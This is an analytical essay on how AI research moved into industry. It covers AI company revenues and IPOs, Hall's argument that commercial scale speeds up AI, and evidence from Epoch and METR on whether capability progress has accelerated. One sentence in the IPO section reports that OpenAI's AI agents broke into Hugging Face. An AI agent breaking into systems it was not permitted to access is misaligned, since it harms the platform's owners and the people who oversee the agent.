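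OpenAI became commercial before it had much to sell. Investors paid for larger models in the hope that customers would follow, whereas in 2012 AlexNet's results came before the investment. The results from AlexNet and its successors had given OpenAI's investors a reason to expect that larger models would be better.

### From ChatGPT to the stock market

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. People had been able to rent its language models through a programming interface for two years, but now anyone could type a question into a web page. Until then, most of the money in machine learning had come from improving other products, such as search. From 2023 the model itself was the product, and companies could charge a monthly subscription for it or bill other businesses according to how much they used it.

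Anthropic's revenue shows how fast the market grew. It was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.58 billion in 2025, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026). Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026) reports revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, about $17 billion of it in the third quarter. Most of the growth came from customers who pay by use, and the five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue.

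OpenAI had about $50 billion in annualised revenue at the end of November 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report. That figure combines active subscriptions with a yearly projection of recent usage, so it is a rate rather than the revenue OpenAI received during the year. It had barely changed in two months and was nearly 20% below OpenAI's internal forecast. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, multiplied by four, would be $68 billion. OpenAI has also begun to sell advertising in ChatGPT, and advertising was the first business to make machine learning profitable.

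Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at $83 each. The offering raised about $81 billion, and sales to partners such as Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were to bring the total to more than $107 billion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The price valued the company at between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion, depending on which shares one counts. The shares fell below $83, then rose to 45% above it in early December. SpaceX had raised $75 billion in June, or $86 billion with additional shares. OpenAI, whose latest funding round valued it at $1.25 trillion, postponed its offering after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

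Profits are harder to judge. Anews reports that Anthropic lost $104 billion over nine months and traces $94.3 billion of that to changes in the value of financing agreements, which became more costly on paper as the company's valuation rose. The remaining loss of about $10 billion is large, but small compared with revenue. Business Today therefore looks mistaken in attributing Anthropic's $80 billion net loss in the first half of 2026 largely to the cost of computing. By the company's preferred measure, adjusted operating income, it made $1.6 billion in that half. OpenAI loses far more. Both companies have promised to buy hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of computing in future years, so they need revenue to keep growing.

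### How much of the field moved

Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson measured industry's share of AI research in a 2023 paper in Science. Their figures, which Brookings lists with their dates, are now old, but they cover the years when most of the shift to industry took place.

| Industry's share of | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| New AI PhDs, by first employer | 21% (2004) | nearly 70% (2020) |
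| Papers at ten leading conferences (at least one industry co-author) | 22% (2000) | 38% (2020) |
| The largest models, by number of parameters | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) |
| Best results on 20 standard tests (alone or with a university) | 26% (2013) | 90% (2022) |

Companies took over the building of the largest and most expensive models, but their share of papers rose much less. In 2020, more than three in five conference papers still had no industry co-author. By 2021, industry's models for ImageNet, a task that a university had once won with two gaming graphics cards, were on average 29 times as large as academic ones.

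US federal agencies other than the Defense Department allocated $1.5 billion to AI research in 2021, and Google spent about the same on DeepMind alone in 2019. In Canada, academic demand for GPUs on the national research computing platform rose 25-fold after 2013, and the platform could meet only a fifth of that demand.

By 2025 companies were making nearly all notable AI models. Stanford HAI counts 95 notable models for that year, of which 87 came from industry, five from companies and universities together, one from academia alone and two from other bodies. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba made 42 of the 95.

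The count credits a model to its builder, not to whoever had the ideas. It leaves out models that companies use internally and never announce, as well as contributions other than models, such as datasets, tests and better training methods, which universities can still afford to produce. A model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars counts the same as a cheap one. The selection method also favours rich organisations, because one way onto the list is to advance the state of the art, which now usually takes a great deal of compute.

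The number of notable models is also a poor guide to spending. Fewer appeared in 2025 than in 2024, while private investment in AI companies rose 127.5% to $344.7 billion, according to *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026). Corporate investment, which also includes mergers, acquisitions and share offerings, reached $581.7 billion. American companies received $285.9 billion of the private investment and Chinese companies $12.4 billion, although the Chinese figure understates the country's spending because much of it passes through state investment funds. Neither private nor corporate investment includes data centres that companies such as Google build with their own revenue.

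### What was different from the 1980s

Typical estimates put commercial investment in AI at about $1 billion in 1985, according to Senator. Corporate investment in 2025 was nearly 200 times as large after inflation, though the two figures probably use different definitions of investment. Size alone would not make today's industry more likely to last than the one in the 1980s, since a large boom can fail as the small one did. Three differences in how today's industry grew are better evidence of whether it will last.

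Machine learning earned money before investors funded it. The expert-system firms had to persuade customers to buy an unfamiliar product and then staff it with specialists. Google added machine learning to a service that people already used, and could see within days whether revenue went up. Senator draws a similar lesson from expert systems, which survived mainly as features of databases and other ordinary software. OpenAI and Anthropic differed less from the expert-system firms, because they relied on investors' money for years, much as Teknowledge had. But some of their most important investors were Microsoft and Google, whose older businesses could absorb a loss.

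Unlike expert systems, the methods also improved with scale. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton wrote in 2012 that they expected better results from faster GPUs and bigger datasets, and results over the following decade confirmed this. A company could therefore be fairly confident that spending more would produce a better model. This is probably the most important of the differences, because without it the extra revenue would have paid for more products but not much progress.

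The last difference is in the hardware. Symbolics and LMI had lost to general-purpose computers, which had a far larger market. Neural networks benefited from a large market, because gamers had paid to develop the GPU before AI researchers needed it. Nvidia now earns most of its revenue from data centres, and AI companies and their cloud providers pay for each new generation of chips. Unlike the buyers of Lisp machines, they can afford to, but if spending on AI falls, the games market is no longer large enough to pay for chips of this kind.

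## The argument that commercial scale speeds up AI, premise by premise

In August 2016, J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist and futurist, argued that AI research might be about to speed up because it was moving from universities to companies. His short, informal blog post, *The coming AI phase change*, contains most of the reasons people now give for thinking that commerce speeds up AI.

Hall had made part of the case about ten years earlier in his book *Beyond AI*. He thought that AI would start to work, people would notice, and money and talent would pour in. Results would then come faster and attract more money. He compared this to aviation, which went from an eccentric hobby to a craze after the Wright brothers demonstrated their aircraft in France. He expected this more mundane process to happen long before the sudden takeoff that some writers then predicted would come once a program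 learned to improve itself.

By 2016 Hall thought this might be starting, partly because of money. Academic researchers had too little of it, so they had looked for ingenious methods that would run on weak computers, and those methods tended to be brittle. Hall thought the brain was robust because it did many things by brute force. He guessed that a machine able to run human-level AI would cost about $1 million, which a company could raise much more easily than a professor.

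His other reason was that companies care more than academic groups about results and less about looking clever. Hall had worked in both academia and industry, and wrote that "in industry you get a lot more done that is useful". His example was DARPA's desert race for driverless vehicles. In March 2004 the best vehicle covered 7.3 miles. In October 2005, when the prize was $2 million, five vehicles finished a 131-mile course. A month later another AI researcher told Hall that this was no real advance, because the teams had only combined existing techniques in new ways. Hall thought most technological progress consists of such combinations.

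The race is a strange example of the benefits of industry, because Stanford University won it and Carnegie Mellon's two vehicles came second and third. University researchers made rapid practical progress once somebody rewarded them for finishing the course rather than for having new ideas. This supports Hall's view that incentives matter, but it also shows that a government prize can provide them.

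Hall wrote only that AI might be "on the cusp" of faster growth, and he admitted that if he drew a graph of it, he would not know how to label the vertical axis. People often credit him with a stronger claim. The investor and blogger Peter McCluskey, in *AI Phase Change?* (2016), took him to mean that AI had already accelerated in about 2006, and was puzzled by the word "coming" in Hall's title.

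### The argument in steps

Hall did not set out his argument formally, but it seems to need four premises:

1. When AI research moves into industry, it gets more money, and so more researchers and more compute.
2. More researchers and more compute produce faster progress.
3. Companies have stronger reasons than universities to work on the problems that matter.
4. Useful results bring in revenue, and companies spend some of it on further research.

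The conclusion is that AI advances faster as a large industry than it would have in universities.

The premises form two arguments. The scale argument, from premises 1, 2 and 4, is that research groups with more people and chips make more progress, and that revenue keeps paying for both. The incentive argument, from premise 3 alone, is that the same people with the same computers achieve more when someone judges them by whether the system works.

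The scale argument and the incentive argument could each be right even if the other is wrong. Suppose a government built computing centres as large as today's and let professors decide how to use them. If the scale argument is right, AI would advance about as fast as it does now, even without any customers. Or suppose six engineers leave a university to start a company and have no more compute than before. If the incentive argument is right, they should still make faster progress, although this may be a one-time gain from dropping their least useful projects.

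If investment falls, progress should slow under the scale argument. But if the incentive argument is right, a much smaller industry could keep most of the benefit, as long as researchers still had to satisfy customers.

Hall used both arguments but relied on incentives to answer an objection. The economist Robin Hanson had written that doubling the number of researchers in an area would probably double the number of papers but not useful progress. Hall called this "quite true" and replied that industry would make researchers more productive. He conceded much of premise 2, although he added that money also makes a big difference.

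Premises 1 and 3 were true of the expert-system companies of the 1980s, but premise 2 was not. Whether premise 2 holds depends on the method researchers use, so it can still be true of neural networks.

Premise 3 is harder to assess because "the problems that matter" is vague. Companies work on what customers will pay for. That speeds up progress towards more capable AI only if customers want things that existing systems can't do and solving their problems teaches researchers something general. Making a chatbot cheaper to run, for example, is useful but may not make AI more capable.

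### How well aviation fits

Hall said that aviation had almost no money before 1910. By the end of the 1920s Pan American was running scheduled international flights in eight-passenger aircraft, and capabilities then grew exponentially until the 1960s. This looks like a feedback loop between success and investment, but the details support only part of his argument.

The crucial idea in aviation came before the money. According to Hall, many people knew how to build a machine with enough lift to leave the ground but did not understand that the real problem was balance and control. The Wrights, who made bicycles, did understand this, and they flew in 1903, about five years before their demonstrations in France. Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had a large government grant and failed. Once others understood the problem, they quickly replaced the Wrights' steering method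 with a better one. AI's recent history is similar, since the Toronto group's cheap success in 2012 came before most of the investment. In both cases, money seems to have been much more useful after someone had found an approach worth funding.

Aviation also provides little evidence about the incentive argument, because it never moved from academia to industry. It began with hobbyists and inventors, who already cared whether their machines flew.

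Aviation's money also came largely from governments. During the First World War, armies and navies bought tens of thousands of aircraft. Pan American depended heavily on government contracts to carry mail, and governments paid for much of the early development of jet engines. Aviation is fairly good evidence that large sums can speed up a technology once its basic problem has been solved, but weaker evidence that the money must come from private customers.

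Later history also fits Hall's argument poorly. Airliners today fly no faster than those of the 1960s, although the industry is many times larger. Airlines wanted cheaper seats more than faster flights, so manufacturers focused on fuel use and cost. A large industry with strong incentives can therefore stop improving on the measure outsiders care about most while still improving on others.

### Solar panels, hypertext and computers

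McCluskey looked for other industries that had gone through a similar change. He had trouble because it is hard to estimate how fast a technology advanced while academics still dominated it.

He first tried solar panels, which were hyped for a long time before they became commercially important. He looked at Swanson's law, the observation that the price of solar modules falls by about a fifth each time total production to date doubles. He saw only weak signs of a change around 2007, and was not sure that academics had ever dominated the field.

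This weakens the scale argument less than it may seem to, because Swanson's law relates price to cumulative production, not to time. If manufacturers sell panels faster, production doubles sooner and the price falls faster each year, even though the line on the graph stays straight. The law describes an industry in which scale brings progress, though the progress comes from manufacturing experience and not necessarily from research.

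McCluskey saw a much clearer change in hypertext, meaning documents with links to other documents. Before the 1990s, a hypertext system needed a big company to finance hardware and marketing. After the internet spread, someone could give away a small amount of code instead. People adopted hypertext extremely quickly, but the software was hardly more powerful than before, except that links became more useful as more people published pages. McCluskey took this as weak evidence against the idea that AI was speeding towards human-level ability.

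He could therefore accept half of Hall's hypothesis. He thought it quite likely that something important had happened to AI in about 2006, and that AI had begun to affect people's lives faster. He was less sure that it had also begun to approach human intelligence faster. Adoption can surge with no change in the pace of research, because a tool that improves steadily may be useless for years and then become good enough to use. Companies can also let people benefit sooner from existing research by turning it into products.

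Whether AI progress is speeding up depends partly on how it is measured. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, points out that progress that slows on one measure always accelerates on some other. Machine translation, for example, appeared to be slowing in percentage accuracy. But a gain of one percentage point arguably adds much more to a translator's usefulness when it is already about 90% accurate than when it is about 30% accurate, so usefulness could have been growing faster even as gains in accuracy slowed.

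A reader who had worked at Xerox PARC, a corporate laboratory in California that developed much of the modern personal computer, gave McCluskey another comparison. Before personal computers sold in large numbers, a private laboratory could afford to build its own hardware and so find out what ordinary people would be able to do years later. Once they did sell in large numbers, this no longer made sense, because specialised machines could not keep up with ones sold in commercial quantities. The reader thought the same had happened in graphics, where Silicon Graphics stayed ahead for a long time but lost its lead once video games created a mass market for graphics chips.

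McCluskey answered that these examples would be relevant if AI was taking off because of economies of scale. He thought Hall's more important point was that industry has better incentives than academia, and computer makers had worked under those incentives for many decades. With hindsight, the reader's point was at least as important, since AI gained from the mass market for games chips regardless of what motivated its researchers. In *Moore's Law and AGI Timelines* (2017), McCluskey noticed that graphics chips had started to become more important for AI than ordinary processors in the mid-2000s, and wondered whether this was a coincidence.

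### Hanson's case against acceleration

McCluskey had raised Hall's hypothesis in reply to Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016). The book describes a future economy run by "ems", software copies of human brains. Hanson expected ems within about a century, so his scenario required conventional AI to take longer. He argued that AI had not been speeding up and that more money would not change this much.

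His main evidence came from conversations with AI researchers. Since 2012 he had been asking them how far their own subfield had moved towards human-level ability in the past twenty years, and whether the pace had changed. A typical answer to the first question was 5 to 10% of the way. At that rate, the full distance would take 200 to 400 years.

The answers do not clearly show that the pace was constant. The summary in AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) mentions only one expert who saw acceleration, but Hanson kept adding answers after the page appeared. Of the nine entries that now cover acceleration, four say progress sped up, two say it slowed down and three say it kept about the same pace. Only one of the five entries from 2012 to 2014 reports a speedup, compared with three of the four from 2015 and 2016. This pattern is consistent with AI speeding up as companies arrived,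 but nine answers are far too few to show that it did, and the later ones came from different subfields.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, objected in *Book Review* (2016) that Hanson had preferred informal conversations to published surveys of hundreds of researchers, who generally expected human-level AI in less than fifty years. McCluskey partly defended Hanson in *AGI Timelines* (2016), on the grounds that Hanson had asked experts about progress they had already seen, and that forecasts based on a past record often do better than those based on experts' hopes. McCluskey thought a good forecaster should use both.

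McCluskey's own, better objection was that Hanson used the median subfield. The median makes sense if human-level AI needs separate successes in many subfields, but much less sense if one approach can succeed and make the others obsolete. Neural networks later did much of this in language, speech and vision.

The forecast now looks poor. One expert on Hanson's list estimated in 2013 that language research had covered 20% of the distance to human level over twenty years, and another estimated 10% in 2016. ChatGPT appeared in 2022. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander later credited the 352 experts who answered a formal survey in 2016 with foreseeing the AI revolution. However, Hanson could still be right that extra research money brings diminishing returns, even if he was wrong about the date.

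### Hanson on money and hardware

Alexander's second objection was that the old pace should not be expected to continue, because the future would have a bigger economy, better supporting technology and more money for AI research. Hanson had already argued that increases in research funding usually bring much less than proportionate increases in progress, citing a study of government spending on agricultural research. Alexander thought that crops were a poor guide to AI and that private research funding often had larger effects than public funding.

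McCluskey pointed out that Hanson also cites Ulku (2004) elsewhere in the book. *R&D, Innovation, and Economic Growth* covers all kinds of research spending in 30 countries from 1981 to 1997. Ulku measured innovation by the US patents that each country's inventors applied for, and research by a stock of accumulated spending in which older spending counts for less each year. A 1% larger stock went with about 0.2% more innovation, but only in rich countries with large markets. The other rich countries seemed to rely on know-how from abroad.

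If AI followed the same rule, doubling the research stock would bring only about 15% more innovation, and a hundredfold increase would bring about 2.5 times as much. Hanson was right that the returns in this study were much less than proportionate, but they were not zero. Alexander overstated Hanson's position when he summarised it as the claim that the amount of research "does not affect technological progress". AI's move to industry increased spending so much that it could have sped up progress considerably even with poor returns.

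Ulku's figure is not a sound estimate for AI, because the study compares whole countries and patents vary greatly in value. Other evidence supports Hanson, though, and Alexander himself later publicised some of it. His 2018 blog post *Is Science Slowing Down?* reports economists' data suggesting that the average researcher's contribution to economic growth has fallen about 25-fold in ninety years.

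Hanson's remaining argument was that better hardware makes better algorithms possible, since algorithms had improved at about the same rate as hardware had become cheaper. Researchers may have many more ideas than they can test, so faster computers let them find the good ones sooner. His evidence came from Grace, who had found that gains from algorithms were roughly 50 to 100% as large as gains from hardware in the areas she studied. Chess programs, for example, had improved steadily for four decades, with perhaps half of the improvement due to hardware.

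McCluskey noted that Grace had not examined whether hardware caused the improvement in algorithms. Something else could have driven both. He put the chance that Hanson was right below 50%, but by December 2017 he had moved closer to Hanson's view, partly because of how researchers had improved neural networks. They had long believed that the rule for turning a unit's inputs into its output had to be a smooth curve. A simpler rule with a sharp corner worked better, and they struggled to explain why. This looks more like trial and error than theory, and trial and error goes faster with more compute.

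The link between hardware and algorithms, if it is real, supports the scale argument. A company that can afford many more chips can use the extra compute to test more ideas, without waiting for chips to get cheaper. Hanson thought the link was bad news for AI because he expected hardware to improve more slowly in future, but his reasoning works best for a field with a fixed budget, as academic AI more or less was.

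In his reply, *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson claimed less expertise on how likely his scenario was and mostly discussed whether a world of ems would be good. The disagreement about research money therefore remained unresolved. McCluskey gave Hanson about a 15% chance of being basically right about the timing of AI, given his assumptions about ems.

Hanson and McCluskey also disagreed about whether the money would last. By 2019 Hanson was suggesting that the AI boom was not very different from earlier ones. McCluskey replied in *Another AI Winter?* (2019) that companies get faster and somewhat wiser feedback than academics do, so future booms and busts should be shorter and stay closer to the long-term trend. He gave a 10% chance of a clear decline in AI over the next five years or so. AI instead grew enormously. This growth fits premise 4, but investors' money mattered more than revenue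 during most of those years, and a boom can't show how research would fare in a bust.

### Which evidence tests which premise

Much of the disagreement in 2016 arose because people used evidence about one premise to settle another. Hanson's survey, for instance, was about the pace of progress and could not show why progress was fast or slow.

| Evidence | What it can test | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
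| Company accounts, staff numbers and chip counts | Premise 1, more resources | Much of the spending serves customers, not research |
| Experiments with more or less compute; sudden changes in funding or chip supply | Premise 2, progress from resources | Poorer laboratories can copy richer ones |
| Researchers' work before and after they join companies; prizes such as DARPA's | Premise 3, better incentives | Companies choose whom to hire and often publish less |
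| Research budgets when sales or share prices fall | Premise 4, continued funding from revenue | The present industry has not been through a long slump |
| Expert surveys and trends in test scores | Whether progress sped up at all | The answer depends on the scale, and the cause remains unknown |
| Histories of other technologies | Whether success and investment can feed each other | Research often began outside universities, with public money |

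A faster rise in test scores would fit both the scale argument and the incentive argument. Telling them apart would require comparing a company with a public laboratory that has as much compute and equally good staff. The two should progress at similar rates if scale is what matters, and the company should progress faster if incentives matter more. Such pairs are rare, because the organisations with the most compute are nearly all companies.

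## Whether progress sped up as the industry grew

On the best available measures, the most capable AI systems have improved about twice as fast since 2024 as in the few years before. It is much harder to say whether progress sped up when AI moved from universities into companies, because no measure of capability covers both periods. The measures in use today start in 2019 or later, when companies already built most large models.

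### Compute, efficiency and price

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Jaime Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) estimated how many operations it took to train more than a hundred important systems since the 1950s. Until about 2010, this training compute doubled roughly every 20 months, about as fast as chips improved. After that it doubled about every six months, or quadrupled every year. From late 2015, companies also trained some models with 10 to 100 times as much compute as others of the time. Epoch AI has since estimated that compute for the leading models grew four- to fivefold a year.

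But training compute is an input, so its growth doesn't directly measure progress. A company can double it and get a disappointing model, or improve its model through a better method without using more compute. Training compute figures also leave out the compute used for experiments and by models while answering.

Algorithmic efficiency is closer to what researchers mean by progress, though nobody can measure it well. A common estimate from 2024 is that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls about threefold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives a higher figure. Published estimates differ too much to show whether the rate changed in any particular year.

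Another measure of progress is the price of using a model that reaches a fixed test score. Stanford HAI's AI Index for 2025 tracked the cheapest model that matched GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, on a test of general knowledge. The price of a million tokens (words or pieces of words) fell from $20 in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024, or about 19-fold a year. Better methods lower this price, but so do cheaper chips and thinner profit margins. The price also shows only what it costs to do something companies could already do, so it could fall quickly even if the best systems did not improve.

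### How many tests become one number

A test, or benchmark, is useful only for a while. Early systems all score near zero and later ones all score near 100%, and at either end the test can't tell a good model from a better one. The Epoch Capabilities Index gets around this by placing models and benchmarks on one scale. Ho and colleagues developed the method, which assumes that

expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

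where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α says how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) traces an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If α is 1, a model one unit above the benchmark should score 73%, and a model two units above it 88%.

A program looks for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known results. The 2025 paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The program can compare two models that have no benchmarks in common if other models have scores on both models' benchmarks. For example, an old model might have results only on easy benchmarks and a new one only on hard benchmarks, but scores from models tested on both sets show how much harder the second set is.

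The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes scores relative to two familiar models, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. We can say that scores rose twice as many points in one year as in another, but not that a model at 160 is twice as good as one at 80. Comparisons between years also depend on the assumed curve, because a different curve would stretch some parts of the scale more than others and could make a straight trend curved.

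According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, it rises by as much as it did from GPT-4 to GPT-5 about every 20 months. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026, and none of the models Epoch AI scored over the following weeks beat it.

A single number doesn't show which tasks each model is good at. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while the reverse was true of some Gemini models.

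### The length of tasks

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, measures capability by how long a task takes a person. Its tasks include 66 short pieces of software work that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, and research problems on which most experts make progress within eight hours, according to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*. METR times people on the tasks, tests models on them and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, which it calls the model's time horizon.

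According to Globaia's summary, the time horizon of the best model rose from 2 seconds in 2019 to about 17 hours in April 2026, or roughly fifteen doublings in seven years. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours less reliable.

A model with a horizon of 17 hours fails half of the tasks of that length, so it cannot be left alone for 17 hours. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The tasks are mostly software work with clear goals, so the horizon is weak evidence of how well a model would do jobs in which it is unclear what counts as success.

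### How to find a break in a trend

The simplest way to look for an acceleration is to fit two straight lines to the data, joined at whichever date gives the smallest errors. The ratio of the later slope to the earlier one gives the size of the change. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards, an acceleration of roughly 90%. On METR's measure, Epoch AI found an acceleration of 40%, starting in October 2024.

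Two lines always fit past data at least as well as one, because they can be adjusted in more ways. Epoch AI therefore also tested how well different curves predict later data. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the data up to a given date and measured each curve's error over the next six months. Then it moved the date forward and repeated the test.

On three of the four measures tested, curves that allowed for a speed-up fit the data better than a constant rate of progress. The best fit used separate lines for reasoning models and all other models. Reasoning models are trained to work through intermediate steps before they answer, and OpenAI released the first, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Scores jumped as soon as reasoning models appeared, and these models then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

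The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not trained them for. WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it might miss a real change. But the three measures that did show acceleration rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. Progress may not have accelerated nearly as much in work that is harder to check.

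The slower pace of the earlier period is also somewhat suspect. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and the best model eleven months later scored only 126.5. OpenAI had jumped ahead and its competitors spent the year catching up, so a trend that starts with GPT-4 begins with a flat stretch that makes the later rise look steeper. This may be why Epoch AI's comparison of reasoning models with others, which starts with GPT-4, shows a larger contrast (14 points a year against 6) than the analysis that goes back to December 2021. But the longer analysis relies on scores from before 2023, which Epoch AI regards as very uncertain.

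*METR Time Horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that the length of tasks AI models can complete with 50% success now grows tenfold a year. At 80% success, however, the chart looks more like a pause after GPT-4, a burst of improvement with the first reasoning models, and then a return to the earlier slope. If that is right, part of the acceleration was progress catching up after the pause.

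### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most recent reported speedup is at a single company, Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on eleven weeks of access to the company's internal data and about fifteen interviews with staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

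The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index. According to hugobowne's notes in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, it covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. On this index, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

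Other reasonable analyses give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The blogger Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's own earlier estimate was about 1.7 and that including newer, unreleased models raised it. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's chart and finds that it also fits a sudden jump with Claude Mythos, a new, more capable model family, plus a slope 1.63 times the earlier one.

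Anthropic's speed-up also appears in public scores. On Epoch AI's index, the score of Anthropic's best model rose by about 13 points a year between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, then by about 22 points a year until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. These rates are based on three scores, each with a margin of error of a few points, but they make it unlikely that Anthropic's private benchmarks account for the whole speed-up.

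Outsiders can't properly check METR's conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that revealing what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR took no payment from Anthropic and has no obvious reason to exaggerate. Its estimate deserves weight, but mainly as the judgement of people who saw more of the evidence than anyone else outside the company.

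### Whether the money came first

If commercial growth caused these changes, it should have come before them. Revenue growth has sped up along with progress. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in the first part of 2026.

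| Date of break | What changed | Commercial growth around that time |
|---|---|---|
| About 2010 | Training compute began to double every 6 months instead of every 20 | Companies began to bid for neural-network researchers in late 2012 |
| April 2024 | Best score on the capabilities index went from 8 to 15 points a year | Microsoft had invested in OpenAI in 2019; ChatGPT opened in November 2022 |
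| October 2024 | Length of tasks on METR's measure grew 40% faster | Frontier companies' revenue more than tripled that year |
| October 2025 | Anthropic's models improved about 1.9 times as fast | Anthropic's revenue grew about twelvefold that year |

The change around 2010 is hard to explain by industry money. Training compute had started to grow faster before companies took much interest in neural networks, and the breakthrough of 2012 needed only two gaming chips. Companies began bidding for Hinton's group after that result. Progress attracted money in this case, and treating the money as the cause would be the mistake economists call reverse causation.

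Yet academic budgets could not have sustained this growth for long. At fourfold a year, training compute rises about a millionfold in ten years. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two years, roughly its pace in recent decades, cheaper chips supply only a 32-fold increase over the same period. Most of the rest has to come from spending more money to buy more chips and run them for longer. The first results came without much money, so commercial investment did not start the acceleration, though it later sustained it. This is compatible with the scale argument.

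By 2024 the order had reversed, and investors had been paying for large models for five years when the capabilities index turned upwards. This fits the idea that money drives progress, but less well than it seems to. Investors try to predict which research will succeed, so their money would tend to arrive before a breakthrough even if it contributed nothing. Five years is also long enough that almost any breakthrough in that time would have seemed to confirm the idea.

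Anthropic's revenue and technical progress probably increased each other in 2025. A better coding model brings in customers within weeks, and their payments can fund computing for the next model soon afterwards. Because both effects can happen so quickly, dates and yearly figures can't show how much each contributed.

Diminishing returns make the dates even harder to interpret. Each similar gain in points on the capabilities index has tended to require many times more compute, so spending that multiplies every year may raise scores at only a steady rate. An acceleration does not prove that higher spending caused it either, since spending had already been rising for years.

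### Cheaper chips

Chips have become cheaper fairly steadily, and a steady trend can't by itself explain a sudden change in the pace of progress. Cheaper computing would explain a speed-up around 2010 much better than one in 2024, because around 2010 researchers moved from ordinary processors to graphics chips and got a large one-off saving.

METR also says it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration. This counts against the simplest commercial explanation, that more revenue bought more chips and more chips made better models sooner. Compute may still have been important, because METR's claim is only about a change in the growth rate, and Anthropic's training compute could have kept growing at its old, very high rate.

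### A new method that started small

Reasoning models are the best explanation for the faster progress in 2024. Developers train them by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and a program strengthens whatever led to correct answers. At first companies used little compute for this compared with pre-training, so they could increase it very quickly. If reinforcement learning starts at 1% of the compute used for pre-training and grows tenfold a year while pre-training grows fourfold, it catches up after five years. If it grows a hundredfold a year, it catches up in less than a year and a half. After that it can grow only as fast as the company's total compute, and the extra speed should disappear.

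Popst, a commenter on the Alignment Forum, argues that for this reason the present acceleration may be temporary. Its timing and its concentration in mathematics and programming both support the idea. The expected slowdown had not appeared by the summer of 2026, when the best public scores were still on the same straight line, but this shows only that the method was still producing gains at that point.

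The same method might also explain Anthropic's later acceleration, since the company may have begun large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, points out that the 2024 acceleration was mostly OpenAI's, and that Anthropic's models did not start improving faster until late 2025. If AI assistance had added a second acceleration, one would expect the industry's pace to have doubled twice, but each company's pace roughly doubled only once.

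This is a good objection, and METR's finding about compute does not clearly answer it. A company can move compute from pre-training to reinforcement learning without growing its total compute any faster. METR did see figures for separate kinds of training and may have had good reasons to reject this explanation, but any such reasons are probably redacted. METR thinks that causes other than AI assistance played a large part in late 2025.

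### AI that helps with research

AI assistance is the easiest explanation to rule out for 2024. In an experiment with experienced open-source programmers, tools from early 2025 made tasks take 19% longer, according to a follow-up by METR (2026). Anthropic reports that the amount of code each of its engineers produced stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. If AI tools did not save programmers time in early 2025, they could hardly have doubled the whole industry's pace in 2024.

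By late 2025 the tools were much better. In a follow-up study, METR estimated that AI reduced the time tasks took by 18% for programmers who had been in the first experiment and by 4% for new ones. Both estimates are compatible with no effect. They may also understate the time saved, because the programmers who gained most from AI were less willing to take part in a study that made them work without it. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity.

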